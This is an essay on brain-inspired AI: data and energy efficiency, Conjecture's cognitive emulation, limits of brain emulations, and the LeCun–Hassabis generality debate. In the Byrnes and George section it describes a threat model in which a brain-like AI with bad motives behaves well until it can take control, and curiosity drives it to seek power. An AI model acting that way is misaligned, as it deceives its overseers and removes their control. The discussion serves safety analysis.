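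Byrnes can answer that he needs to know only what a circuit is for. This works well for a circuit that produces a rhythm, because programmers already know how to produce one, but less well for the neocortex, where they would have to copy a way of learning that nobody yet knows how to program. Michael Stryker, a neurobiologist at the University of California, San Francisco, wrote for the workshop that his field is "still clueless" about how the human brain represents causes, symbols and other minds. Byrnes thought that neuroscientists already vaguely understand the neocortex, but he called this a gut feeling without much justification, and he knew that many of them expect the work to take centuries.

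In the workshop report, Fellous and colleagues give a shorter but still long timetable. They hope for an electronic twin of a fully mapped mouse brain within five years, a monkey brain within ten, and a human brain after twenty or more, though they add that five-year aims of this kind tend to be too optimistic. Because an electronic twin would be a copy, people could also run it without understanding it.

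To get round the bottleneck, Maël Donoso, of the Swiss company Ouroboros Neurotechnologies, proposes training ordinary AI models on brain recordings as well as text and images (*A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The model would extract whatever is useful in the recordings without a scientist having to explain it first. Today's models learn from what people visibly do, including what they say and write. Donoso hopes the recordings contain brain activity that never shows up in behaviour, such as the weighing-up that comes before the choice of a word.

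Because recordings are scarce and expensive, he would save them for the steps where they might matter most. One method, reinforcement learning from human brain, targets the stage where companies now use people's ratings to adjust a model's behaviour. The other, chain of thought from human brain, targets step-by-step reasoning, which models now learn partly from written examples.

The proposal is theoretical and depends heavily on the quality of $B^*(t)$. A scanner that blurs the activity of many thousands of neurons may lose the same information that the text lacks. When Gokce and colleagues trained a vision model partly on brain recordings, it became slightly more brain-like and slightly worse at recognising objects. That experiment did not test reasoning, so it is only weak evidence against Donoso's proposal.

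### What a child needs and what a model needs

Even after the advances of 2026, the brain remains the best example of learning a lot from little data. The June 2026 essay *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* estimates that a twelve-year-old has heard about 100 million words, while a leading language model trains on tens of trillions of tokens. The essay puts the gap at roughly four orders of magnitude, but its own figures give at least five. The human figure is also uncertain. The startups.gallery company profile *Flapping Airplanes* allows up to a few billion tokens by adulthood, which would reduce the ratio to about 10,000.

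The essay argues that most of this gap is misleading, mainly because the comparison is between a person who already knows a great deal and a network that starts from random numbers. In a 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues, people finished a simple video game in under two minutes. When the experimenters disguised the objects, so that a ladder or a monster no longer looked like one, people needed more than twenty minutes, so most of their apparent speed came from prior knowledge.

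Some of that knowledge comes from childhood and some from evolution. Evolution's share is what someone copying the brain would most want to copy, though people often subtract it as a head start to make the comparison fair. A genome of 750 megabytes is much too small to replace trillions of words, so evolution must have supplied something compact, perhaps a good way of learning and drives such as curiosity that steer a child towards informative experiences.

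A child's words also arrive together with sights, sounds and touch. According to the essay, this other input may match or exceed what a leading model receives, counted in tokens. Byrnes replied in the comments that, as he recalled, more than 99 per cent of the data reaching the brain is visual, yet people who are born blind, or are deafblind, are just as intelligent as anyone else. His reply doesn't rule out some contribution from the senses, but it makes the quantity of data an unlikely explanation.

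Then there is size. The brain has perhaps fifteen times as many synapses as the rumoured number of parameters in Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and larger networks need fewer examples. The scaling formula for the loss gives a rough limit on how much this can explain. One of its terms, $A N^{-\alpha}$, falls as the model grows, and another, $B D^{-\beta}$, falls as the amount of data grows. When engineers divide a budget sensibly between size and data, these two terms come out about equal. Make the model infinitely large and the size term vanishes, so the data term can double while the loss stays the same. With $\beta$ near 0.37, as in a corrected fit by Besiroglu and colleagues that the essay cites, the data can then shrink by a factor of

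$$2^{1/0.37} \approx 6.5.$$

That is less than one of the five orders of magnitude, so size alone probably doesn't close the gap. The formula may not hold for networks so far beyond the range of the experiments, though, and a small change in loss can accompany a large change in ability.

Byrnes thinks a real difference in algorithms remains, and he proposes a fairer test in which any known general learning algorithm spends the equivalent of eighteen years in virtual worlds, videos and books, then gets thirty hours in a car. He says none would learn to drive like a person, or someone would have done it already. EfficientZero V2, an existing system, learns a model of its environment and uses it to plan. Its average score on a set of Atari games passed the human baseline after two hours of play. The essay's author gives about a 60 per cent chance that a much larger version could learn to drive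 as well as a person from around two years of varied driving, which is still far more than thirty hours.

The gap in energy use is even larger. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, notes in the workshop report that a brain runs on about 20 watts, which comes to roughly 3.2 megawatt-hours over eighteen years. Epoch AI estimated in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (September 2026) that Colossus 2, the largest AI data center then operating, had 946 megawatts of computing equipment. At full power, that equipment would use as much energy in about twelve seconds as a brain uses in those eighteen years.

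A training run that occupied all of Colossus 2 for three months would consume as much energy as 650,000 such childhoods. But a company can copy a model after training it once, while every child has to learn from the beginning. The 20-watt figure also leaves out the energy used by the rest of the body, by teachers and schools, and by the generations of animals through which the brain evolved.

Saving data may also conflict with saving energy. According to the essay, most ways of learning more from each example, such as imagining many possible outcomes before acting, require extra computation. Smith similarly suspects that models that need less data might be larger than today's and no cheaper to run, according to TBPN Digest's *Flapping Airplanes raises $180M at $1.5B valuation to train human-level AI* (2026). Byrnes disagrees sharply and guesses that one gaming graphics card could train a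 human-level system from scratch.

Much of the brain's energy efficiency comes from its physical structure. It stores memories where it computes, so it uses little energy moving data, and most of its neurons are inactive at any moment. Engineers who want that efficiency have to copy features of the hardware, and Fellous and colleagues list an AI supercomputer that uses less than a kilowatt among their hopes for twenty years or more from now. A learning algorithm copied from the cortex and run on ordinary chips could learn from little data and still use a great deal of electricity.

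### Safety through resemblance

In early 2023 the AI safety company Conjecture proposed limiting its own designs to systems that imitate human thinking. Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* describes systems that would be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". They would copy human reasoning without simulating neurons. Their internal code could take any form, provided that it produced the results a human mind would logically reach and did nothing unexplained in the background.

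Conjecture calls computation that works for reasons nobody understands "Magic", and wants to use as little of it as possible. Its engineers would build systems out of simpler parts and keep track of any part they could not explain, so that they could predict what each whole system could do. That should let them keep the systems' abilities at roughly the human level, where people have long experience of what goes wrong. As a test, the systems should be able to replace the people in any safety plan without much change in how the plan works. Conjecture would then use the systems to work on controlling stronger AI.

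Conjecture, then, is drawn to brain-like designs mainly because of the ceiling that their critics complain about. It is unclear whether that ceiling would hold, but a more immediate difficulty is that human experts also rely on Magic, meaning computation nobody understands. Conjecture admits that this describes much of human intuition. A chess grandmaster, for example, sees a good move long before she can justify it. A system without that intuition might be easy to inspect but play chess badly. Conjecture also withheld most technical details for fear of helping competitors, and several readers complained that they could not tell how the company meant to proceed.

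The case for emulating brains before building any other advanced AI is that a faithful copy should behave like the person who was scanned, and people can choose someone they have reason to trust. Nobody would understand how the copy works any better than they understand the original brain. Conjecture mentions Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI risk, as someone who finds this approach appealing, and contrasts it with its own aim of building a machine that is understandable in itself.

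The chief problem with emulating brains is timing. Byrnes expects researchers to build human-level AI well before they can copy a personality, because a learning algorithm can still be useful with errors that would turn a copied person into somebody else. If he is right, an emulation programme might produce the algorithm years before it produced a copy of a trustworthy person.

Another reason Minai wants machines to resemble people is that cooperation depends partly on being able to guess what others are thinking. He expects this to be harder with a machine whose mind was formed entirely by training. He would give AI drives and emotions modelled on those of animals, chosen to build "dogs, not wolves". Zador also points to domestication as a possible source of ideas.

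Christopher Kanan, a computer scientist at the University of Rochester who attended the same workshop, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He regards language-model assistants as tools without goals of their own, and worries less about their motives than about who controls them. Humanlike systems would learn continually, direct themselves and pursue their own aims. "They may not want what we want," he writes. Kanan sees danger in the independence that Minai considers essential to general intelligence. Dogs are also a slightly awkward model, because people bred them for good behavior over thousands of years.

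### Byrnes and George

Byrnes and Dileep George agree about much of how the brain works but draw opposite conclusions about safety. George, who works across neuroscience and AI, co-founded Numenta and Vicarious and moved to DeepMind in 2022. Both men think that the cortex runs much the same learning algorithm throughout, and that this algorithm may be the key to AGI. Both also expected language models to fall short of AGI. George compared them to airships, which were impressive until aeroplanes overtook them. That expectation looks weaker after a year in which AI systems settled famous open problems, although it could still prove right about other abilities, such as running a company for years without help.

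George wants to find the cortical algorithm, but Byrnes wants someone to work out first how to give a machine that runs it decent motives. An engineer who copied only the cortex would leave out the older brain regions whose drives make people care about food, friendship or another person's pain. The machine would learn well, but its goals would come from whatever reward the engineer wrote. Byrnes offers high-functioning sociopaths as proof that competence doesn't depend on kindness. He now expects brain-like AI to have radically nonhuman motives unless researchers solve this problem, and he considers it a threat to human survival.

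This weakens much of the hope that a brain-like machine would be safe because people are. By Byrnes's own account, the cortex is the easiest part of the brain for researchers to reinvent, and the regions behind human decency are the hardest to understand. The easiest way to build a brain-like machine therefore leaves out the regions that were supposed to make it safe.

George has suggested that people will notice problems as AI develops and adapt to them. This is reasonable, because it is hard to design motives for an algorithm that nobody has yet seen, and engineers usually learn a lot from early failures. Byrnes answers that a clever machine with bad motives could behave well until it had a chance to take control, and that companies could make money from it in the meantime. Even a drive that sounds harmless, such as curiosity, could cause trouble, because a machine with no other motive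 might seek power over people in case they stopped giving it interesting things to do. Byrnes also thinks the fine details of the cortex would do almost nothing to solve the problem of motives. If he is right, studying those details first brings the danger closer without helping to prevent it.

### When delay is the point

None of these people proposes to forbid other designs. Conjecture's restriction applies only to its own work. One reader asked whether the company hoped lawmakers would eventually ban systems trained in the usual way, but the proposal contains no such demand. Byrnes asks researchers to do things in a different order, and he was unenthusiastic about government regulation of large training runs when he replied to George. Donoso would add brain data to existing models. Fellous and colleagues want funding, training and shared equipment, and they worry that mainstream AI will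 leave no room for NeuroAI. The ban that Sanders and Casar proposed depends on what a system can do, so it would also cover a superintelligent machine modelled on the brain.

The objection that brain-like designs would slow research therefore applies to a rule that these advocates do not support. It also depends on the view that slower is worse. Someone who hopes that AI will soon cure diseases would expect each year of delay to harm people. Conjecture calls its approach a "slower path" to AGI and accepts the delay for the sake of safety, because it considers the race to build increasingly general and powerful systems intrinsically dangerous. Byrnes would be glad if researchers left understanding the cortex until last, provided that they had already done the work on motives.

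Delay helps only if people use the extra time, and only if it affects everyone who might build the dangerous system. A single company that restricts itself to humanlike designs slows itself down while its rivals carry on. Some of Conjecture's readers raised this objection at once, and one thought the company would have needed to start about seven years earlier to compete. Restricting every laboratory would avoid the problem, but it would also stop research on any safe designs that don't resemble a brain.

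## Whether a brain-like design limits what a machine can do

Some of the brain's limits come from living tissue, and a silicon machine built like a brain would not have them. Yet Conjecture and the critics of brain-like designs both assume that such a machine would inherit the brain's limits.

### Tissue and organisation

One way to sort the brain's limits is to ask which of them a whole brain emulation, the most faithful copy possible, would still have.

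| Limit | Size in people | In an emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Signal speed | 100,000 to a million times slower than in a processor | Disappears on fast enough chips |
| Firing rate | A few spikes per second on average in the cortex | Rises with the speed of the simulation |
| Skull volume | Room for about $10^{11}$ neurons and $10^{14}$ synapses | Disappears, though nobody knows how to add neurons usefully |
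| Energy | About 20 watts | Becomes an electricity bill |
| Lifespan | Rarely more than 100 years | Disappears, if the copied mind stays sound |
| Working memory | About seven items | Stays |
| Deliberate thought | One train of thought at a time | Stays, but runs faster |

Shashua made the signal-speed comparison in 2012. The firing rate and the numbers of neurons and synapses come from Zheng and Meister's *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024). The working-memory figure goes back to the psychologist George Miller, whom *Artificial Stupidity* cites for a limit of 7 ± 2 items.

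The first five limits come from biological tissue, but removing them takes a lot of hardware. *Artificial Stupidity* also cites an estimate by Bostrom that the brain performs at most about $10^{17}$ operations per second. An emulation that ran a thousand times faster than a person could therefore need $10^{20}$ operations per second, or more if the simulation were inefficient.

A mind that never died could run out of memory, but this does not look like an urgent problem. Zheng and Meister allow 5 bits for each synapse, which gives the brain at most $5 \times 10^{14}$ bits of storage. They calculate that a person who took in 10 bits every second, day and night, for a hundred years would acquire about $3 \times 10^{10}$ bits. On those figures, the synapses have room for about 16,000 such lifetimes, though the brain surely stores information much less compactly than that. It is harder to guess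 whether an emulated person would still be sane, or willing to learn anything, after a thousand years.

Designs that copy the brain more loosely would keep fewer of these limits. A navigation program that borrows its algorithm from grid cells doesn't inherit a seven-item memory limit, and training a transformer on brain recordings doesn't change its architecture. The claim that a brain-like design limits capability is most plausible for emulations and for designs that copy the brain's large-scale organisation.

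### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister mainly study the pace of human behaviour, which they put at about 10 bits per second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. They measure a task by working out how many different actions would change its outcome and how predictable each action is. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits per second. Hitting a key slightly harder doesn't count towards the rate, because it doesn't change the text.

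Finger speed doesn't seem to explain why people process information so slowly. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, then solves it from memory. The cube has about $2^{65}$ possible arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. One record holder memorized the cube in about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second for looking and remembering alone.

Estimates for other activities range from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to perhaps 50 for recognising objects, with speech at 39. Zheng and Meister think the speech figure is too high because it ignores much of the redundancy in language. Even 50 bits per second is a tiny fraction of what the senses collect. One cone cell can transmit about 270 bits per second, and each eye has 6 million cones, so the cones in one eye can transmit 1.6 billion bits per second, of which the brain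 keeps only about one part in a hundred million.

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but thought that unconscious processes such as walking might run at much higher rates (*Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study*, Case Western Reserve University, 2025). *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) explains why the method would miss such processes. Someone solving a Rubik's cube chooses only a few turns each second, but the method leaves out the finely timed work of the fingers and the sense of touch. The brain might also have a stream of plans that runs faster than behaviour, and Jiang treats its speed as an open question.

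A machine limited to 10 bits per second could still have superhuman ideas, because the rate is a poor guide to the quality of thought. Choosing among 35 legal chess moves yields at most about five bits, however long the player takes and however good the move is. Finding a hundred-page mathematical proof might take a lifetime, but the proof contains perhaps 300,000 characters. At one bit per character, a typist working at 10 bits per second could copy it in a little over eight hours.

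### The body's clock

The slow pace may not result from the brain's organisation. Jiang notes that mammals' brains grew several thousandfold in volume over the course of evolution, while their main rhythms kept similar frequencies. The neuroscientist György Buzsáki has suggested that muscles help to set this pace. The proteins that make muscles contract are much the same in all mammals, so commands from any mammal's brain have to arrive within similar windows of time.

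Jiang uses this to argue against the hope that implants will let people think and communicate thousands of times faster, because an implant would speed up one part of the system and leave the rest slow. An emulation could avoid the problem by speeding up its simulated neurons, body and surroundings together. Their relative timing would stay the same, so the person inside would notice nothing odd.

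The difficulty would return if the emulation had to control a real robot. At a thousand times human speed, a tenth of a second's delay in the robot's arm would seem like 100 seconds to the emulation. Circuits that evolved to correct movements in progress might work poorly with such a long delay.

### One train of thought

The brain's limit to a single train of thought is more likely to be a real flaw in the design. When two tasks compete for attention, people have to delay the second until they have dealt with the first. At a party they can follow one conversation but not ten. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time, although Zheng and Meister point out that a player who could examine many at once would have a large advantage.

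The bottleneck must come from how the brain connects or controls its neurons, because the brain has no shortage of them. One realistic simulation of a decision-making circuit needs only 2,000 neurons, and hundreds of such circuits would fit in a square millimetre of cortex. The image-recognition network AlexNet has 650,000 units, about as many as there are neurons in a few square millimetres of cortex. The human prefrontal cortex has enough neurons for 5,000 fruit fly brains. Zheng and Meister know of no convincing explanation of how the bottleneck arises.

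They suggest that the restriction dates from the first nervous systems, which probably steered an animal towards food or away from danger. An animal can move in only one direction at a time, so it needs to make only one decision at a time. If human thought reuses that machinery, it may have kept the restriction without needing it. An engineer who understood the mechanism might be able to remove the restriction, but copying the brain without that understanding would reproduce it.

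Zador told Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" the speed limit on human conscious thought. In the same article, Meister imagines having 1,000 thoughts in parallel, each at 10 bits per second, which would shrink the gap between the senses and behaviour a thousandfold. The owner of an emulation could get something similar by running 1,000 copies of it. Each copy would still think about one thing at a time, and the copies would have to talk or write to one another, as people in a company do.

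Notes can also make up for a small working memory, as Turing's clerk showed, but perhaps not completely. A mathematician can write down twenty facts and still miss a connection that would be obvious to someone who could think about all twenty at once. If some discoveries require thinking about that many facts at once, a faster emulation might keep missing them.

### A thousand years in a year

*The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) reports the economist Robin Hanson's estimate that emulations might typically think about 1,000 times faster than people, and sometimes a million times faster. At the lower speed, an emulation would do a thousand years of thinking in one calendar year, enough for 25 consecutive forty-year careers. A good physicist with that much time would probably outdo every living physicist at any problem that needs only thought.

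Many problems need more than thought. The technology writer Kevin Kelly stresses this in an article for *WIRED*. Cells take days or months to respond to an experiment, Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, argues, and even physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. Suppose that thinking takes up nine tenths of a research project and waiting for experiments takes up the rest. If the thinking goes a thousand times faster, the project as a whole goes only about ten times faster:

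$$\frac{1}{0.1 + 0.9/1000} \approx 9.9.$$

Speed also buys surprisingly little in problems where the number of possibilities explodes. Imagine a chess player who examines every legal move, every reply to it, and so on. If each position offers about 35 moves, looking $d$ moves ahead means examining $35^d$ positions. A player who thinks a thousand times faster can look ahead by only

$$\frac{\log 1000}{\log 35} \approx 1.9$$

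extra moves, or roughly one more by each side. A millionfold speed-up buys fewer than four.

Human players don't search this way. If a strong player considers only three promising moves in each position, the same thousandfold speed-up lets them look about six moves further ahead. The speed-up therefore helps a player more if they have good judgment about which moves to ignore. Every machine that searches through possible moves faces the same explosion in the number of positions as a brain does. Deep Blue's advantage was its much higher starting speed. If a person examines one position a second, an emulation running a thousand times faster is still about 200,000 times slower than Deep Blue.

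### LeCun and Hassabis

Some critics think the brain suits only a narrow range of problems, which they consider a deeper limit than its speed or memory. Kelly argued in 2017 that humans do not have general-purpose minds. He sees human intelligence as a very specific kind that evolved to keep one species alive on one planet and occupies a corner of an enormous space of possible minds. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and for many years a leading AI researcher at Meta, holds a similar view. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* records that in Paris in February 2025 he called human intelligence "quite specialized" and gave this as a reason for disliking the term AGI.

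The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* describes a public quarrel over LeCun's view in December 2025. He said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence and that people's belief in their own generality is "simply an illusion". He gave the example of chess, which he said people are bad at because they explore possible moves too slowly and cannot hold enough of them in memory.

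Hassabis, now the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, as the no-free-lunch theorem implies. But he thought a general system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described brains and large AI models as "approximate Turing Machines". As for chess, he found it amazing that people with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering had invented it at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

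Two months later, LeCun and three co-authors replied in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They say that people define generality by what humans can do and then hold up humans as the model of it, which is circular. They argue that humans adapt very well, but only to the kinds of task that mattered to their ancestors. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, often considered the best chess player in history, who is good at chess compared with other people but is easily beaten by a program that runs on an ordinary computer. They add that many animals have abilities humans lack, such as echolocation.

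They reply to Hassabis's point about Turing machines that it's far from obvious that brains are even approximately Turing machines. Even if they are, people have finite time, memory and attention, so they can handle only "a tiny sliver of possible problems". People feel general because they can't see their own blind spots.

The example of Carlsen shows that the best human chess player can be far from the best possible player, but it doesn't show that the brain's way of learning is narrow. LeCun himself blames people's poor chess on slow search and a small memory. Search is slow partly because brain tissue is slow, so a copy of Carlsen on faster hardware would have less of this problem. Carlsen also learned to play a game that none of his ancestors needed for survival, and he learned it better than any other human.

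### General and universal intelligence

The background to Hassabis's distinction is universal intelligence, a precise measure that Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They imagine an agent that repeatedly acts and receives an observation and a reward from its environment. In one of their examples, two coins are tossed, and the player earns a dollar for correctly guessing whether they will show zero, one or two heads. With fair coins the best strategy is always to guess one head, but a clever player would notice if the coins were biased and guess differently.

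They then let the environment be anything a computer could simulate, including games of chance, provided that the total reward never exceeds 1. There are infinitely many such environments, so a plain average is impossible. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, and the agent $\pi$ gets the score

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}.$$

Here $E$ is the set of environments, and $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward the agent can expect in environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. An environment that takes 20 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 30.

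*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that this weighting makes the score depend on which universal machine runs the programs, and that it favours agents that do well in simple environments. Nearly all environments need programs longer than 100 bits, but those that need 100 bits or fewer determine almost the whole score. A world with English-speaking people in it probably needs a far longer program, so it would barely affect the score.

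General intelligence in the ordinary sense is a much weaker requirement. Someone who can learn medicine, plumbing and chess has it, even if they would do badly in most of Legg and Hutter's environments. Hassabis was right that failing at many computable tasks doesn't refute this kind of generality. But he then defined a general system as one that can, in theory, learn *anything* computable, a range as enormous as Legg and Hutter's. That made it easy for Goldfeder and colleagues to reply that humans have neither kind of generality. Much of the disagreement is about how wide a range of tasks a system must be able to learn to count as general.

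Legg and Hutter's measure also leaves out time. Because the agent and the environment take turns, the environment waits while the agent thinks. An emulation running at a thousandth of human speed would get the same score as one running at a thousand times human speed, though only the faster one would be of much use in a laboratory.

### Counting what a brain can compute

LeCun has a more mathematical argument for the "tiny sliver", which he set out years earlier in AI Podcast's *Benchmarks for Human-Level Intelligence*. One optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each is either on or off, the brain receives a million bits at a time from that eye. Now consider every possible rule that answers yes or no to such an input, such as a rule for whether it shows a cat. With $n$ bits there are $2^n$ different inputs, and a rule has to give an answer for each, so the number of rules is

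$$2^{2^n}.$$

Two bits allow 16 rules. A million bits allow so many that the number is far too long to write out, and LeCun concludes that the visual cortex can compute only a tiny fraction of them.

He is right, but a similar proof works for every physical machine. Suppose that it takes $B$ bits to specify everything about a machine, including its program. The machine can then be in at most $2^B$ different states, and each state can embody at most one rule. The fraction of rules within its reach is at most

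$$\frac{2^B}{2^{2^n}} = 2^{\,B - 2^n}.$$

If the brain's synapses store $5 \times 10^{14}$ bits, the brain has slightly too little storage to be capable of learning every possible rule about black and white pictures seven squares wide and seven high. Each picture has 49 bits, and a machine needs $2^{49}$ bits, or about $5.6 \times 10^{14}$, to be capable of learning every rule about them. A computer with a million times the brain's storage could do this for pictures of eight squares by eight, but not nine by nine.

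By this standard no machine anyone could build is general, and the difference between a brain and a vast data centre is one or two rows of squares. The count is therefore no reason to prefer another design to the brain. Nearly all the missing rules are also arbitrary lists of yeses and noes, with no description shorter than the list itself. The count doesn't show whether a design can learn the useful rules, which is what matters.

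LeCun answers the point about usefulness with the example of a gas. Physicists describe a gas by a few numbers, such as its temperature and pressure, and treat the motion of the separate molecules as heat. He says there might be strong patterns in that motion that people are not wired to perceive. He may be right, and that is a good reason for modesty about how general human intelligence is. But to show that some other design would do better, someone would have to find such a pattern and a machine that can learn it.

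LeCun's best argument about brains in particular is a thought experiment from the same interview. A baby's optic nerve is cut and its fibres are reconnected in a random order that never changes. No information is lost, but LeCun is sure the child would never learn to see as well as other people, because cells in the visual cortex mostly connect to their neighbours and the fibres for neighbouring points in the image would now end up far apart.

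The child would be hindered by an inductive bias, the assumption that nearby points belong together. A convolutional network would have the same problem because it processes small patches of an image. An artificial network in which every first-layer unit receives every pixel would be unaffected by the order of the pixels, though it would learn ordinary pictures less efficiently. A brain-like design could therefore inherit a real limit from the brain's wiring. This limit matters only for data that lack familiar spatial structure, and a person who met such data could write a program to work out which fibres used to be neighbours.

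### What Turing machines don't settle

LeCun's count makes every machine look hopelessly narrow. Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines has nearly the opposite fault, because almost every machine looks general when given unlimited time and memory.

A person with enough paper and patience can carry out any program by hand, including Deep Blue's. Deep Blue examined 200 million chess moves a second. Even at one move a second, a person would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its computation, and over 1,100 years to reproduce three minutes. In Turing's sense the person can play chess as well as Deep Blue, but they would run out of time in every real game. Whether a brain-like machine could be superintelligent depends on what it can do in years or centuries, and we can't determine that from computability alone.

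Kelly had made this objection in 2017, when he pointed out that no real computer has infinite time or memory. But he went too far in arguing that, because time matters, only equivalent material can produce equivalent thinking, so a very humanlike mind would need very humanlike tissue. A chip that doesn't resemble a neuron can still keep up with one if it is fast enough. Kelly expected that speed to cost too much, but this is a claim about engineering that cheaper hardware could overturn.

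Running a program is also different from learning one. Turing's machine follows a supplied table of rules, whereas a learner has to find suitable rules from examples. There are $2^{1000}$ possible programs of 1,000 bits, and although a universal machine could try them all in theory, the search would take longer than the stars will last. Practical learning therefore depends on good assumptions about which programs to try, and those built into the brain may suit some problems much better than others.

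Hassabis's remark about the invention of chess is a stronger argument than his theory. People learned quantum mechanics and aircraft design even though evolution did not select them for either. This is direct evidence that the brain's way of learning can handle problems well beyond those that shaped it, although people needed writing, schools and several thousand years to do this.

### Emulations and designs from scratch

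Daniel Eth, who wrote about routes to AGI while at Yale University, thinks that brain emulations would eventually be less powerful than AI designed from scratch. He argues that the brain's architecture constrains an emulation, whereas programmers who start afresh can use any architecture. He also expects emulations to improve more slowly, because the brain is messy and hard to modify. The conclusion matters to him because Bostrom had used it to argue against developing emulations first. Bostrom reasoned that if designed AI will overtake emulations anyway, people will have to live through the dangerous transition to designed AI as well as the transition to emulations.

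Part of this is almost true by definition. A designer who can use any architecture can use a brain-like one, so the best possible design from scratch can't be worse than the best possible brain-like design. That doesn't tell us how big the gap is, or whether both are far above the human level. Eth thinks "tweaks" might take either kind of machine beyond any biological human. He argues that there is a ceiling, but that it is rather high.

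The point about messiness is stronger. Nobody could directly enlarge an emulated brain's working memory, because nobody knows how the brain implements it. But an emulation would be much easier to experiment on than a living person, because researchers could copy it, change one thing, test the result and go back to the original if the change did harm. Such experiments on an emulated person would raise ethical problems, however. A machine that used the brain's learning algorithm without its biological detail, as Byrnes imagines, would be even easier to modify.

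The opposing view treats the human brain as a lower bound on what a machine can do. Evolution had to build the brain from cells, fit it into a skull that could pass through the birth canal, and run it on 20 watts. Engineers who copied the brain could relax all of these constraints, so they should be able to match its abilities and probably exceed them.

It is hard to deny that a faithful emulation would do "at least as well" as a human brain. "Probably better" is clearly right about speed and the number of copies, but less certain about the quality of a single mind. The growth of mammals' brains shows that the basic design still works after an enormous increase in size. But size alone is not enough, since whales have bigger brains than people and are not better at engineering. If people think about one thing at a time because of how the brain controls its neurons, adding more neurons might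 not remove that limit.

Kelly asked in 2017 what evidence we have that the limit of intelligence "is not us". Chess programs had already surpassed the best human players by then, and in 2026 AI systems provided similar evidence in mathematics. These systems are not brain-like, however, so their success shows that performance above the human level is possible, but not that a brain-like machine could reach it.

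The answer also depends on how much of the brain's design engineers may change. Suppose they gave an emulation a working memory of 7,000 items and let it follow a hundred trains of thought at once. If the result no longer counts as brain-like, the capability-limit claim is true by definition and therefore uninteresting. If it still counts, nobody has identified anything in the design that would stop it at a particular level. An unaltered emulation would keep the human limits of seven items and one train of thought, however fast it ran, but it could still write a chess program without those limits, as human programmers did.

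## Whether working only on brain-like designs slows research

A brain-like design could have a very high ceiling and still be a slow way to reach advanced AI. The argument that it would be slow has four premises:

1. Many workable designs do not resemble the brain.
2. Some of them are better than brain-like designs, or easier to build.
3. Nobody can tell in advance which ones these are.
4. A rule that allowed only brain-like designs would stop researchers from finding them.

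Working only on brain-like designs would therefore slow progress, though only people who want faster progress will see that as a drawback. The steps of the argument fit together well enough, but "many" is a guess and "brain-like" can mean almost anything.

### How many designs would work

Hassabis (2017), in *Neuroscience Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, starts from what looks like the opposite assumption, that the space of possible designs for human-level AI is vast and "likely only very sparsely populated" with ones that work. Like Minai, he takes this as a reason to study the brain closely. If he is right, most projects that don't start from the brain will fail.

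But working designs can be rare and still numerous. If one design in a trillion works, and there are $10^{18}$ possible designs, then a million of them work. Hassabis and the critics could both be right, so it matters more whether researchers have any guide to good designs besides the brain. Experiment is clearly such a guide by now, since it led engineers to the transformer and, through it, to the mathematical results of 2026.

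The transformer is only one design, not "many", but one is enough for the critics' argument. Working only on brain-like designs slows research if it excludes a single good design, even if every other excluded design is useless.

### What aircraft kept from birds

Critics of the brain template point out that aeroplanes don't flap. Aeroplanes share the basic physics of the wing with birds. A curved surface, tilted slightly upwards and moving forwards, pushes air down, and the air pushes the wing up. But engineers dropped the bird's way of moving forwards. A bird's wing supplies both lift and thrust, which makes it very hard to imitate. In 1799 the English engineer George Cayley sketched an aircraft with a fixed wing for lift and separate paddles for thrust, and almost every aeroplane since has used separate parts for the two.

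It is less clear how much the first successful engineers learned from birds. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why AI Is Doomed Without Neuroscience* quotes the AI researcher David Pfau, who says the Wright brothers "were obsessed with understanding how birds flew", and adds that they read books on ornithology. Wilbur Wright wrote in 1900 that buzzards seemed to recover their balance by twisting the tips of their wings, and the brothers' aircraft also kept its balance by twisting its wings. But Orville wrote in a 1941 letter that he couldn't think of anything they had first learned from birds. In his account, they worked out a principle and then watched birds to see whether the birds used it. He compared this to learning a trick from a magician, which is much easier once you know what to look for.

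Neuroscientists also have difficulty identifying the principles behind the brain activity they record. Someone who has no idea what a thousand neurons might be computing will probably not find out just by looking at a recording of them. Often the idea has to come from engineering or mathematics first.

Zador, Richards and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence*, object to comparing AI research with aircraft design. They point out that aeronautical engineers are not trying to achieve "bird-level" flight, whereas AI researchers do want to match or exceed human intelligence. They argue that engineers who wanted a machine that could fly through a forest and land on a branch would be wise to study birds very closely.

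This reply works well for human-level AI but less well for superintelligence. An airliner flies faster and carries more than any bird, but it can't land on a branch. Similarly, a machine might be far better than people at mathematics but clumsy at much that a child finds easy. It would not be superintelligent in the full sense, and its builders would still have to solve some problems that brains already solve well. The comparison therefore suggests that the brain is a more useful guide for some abilities than for others.

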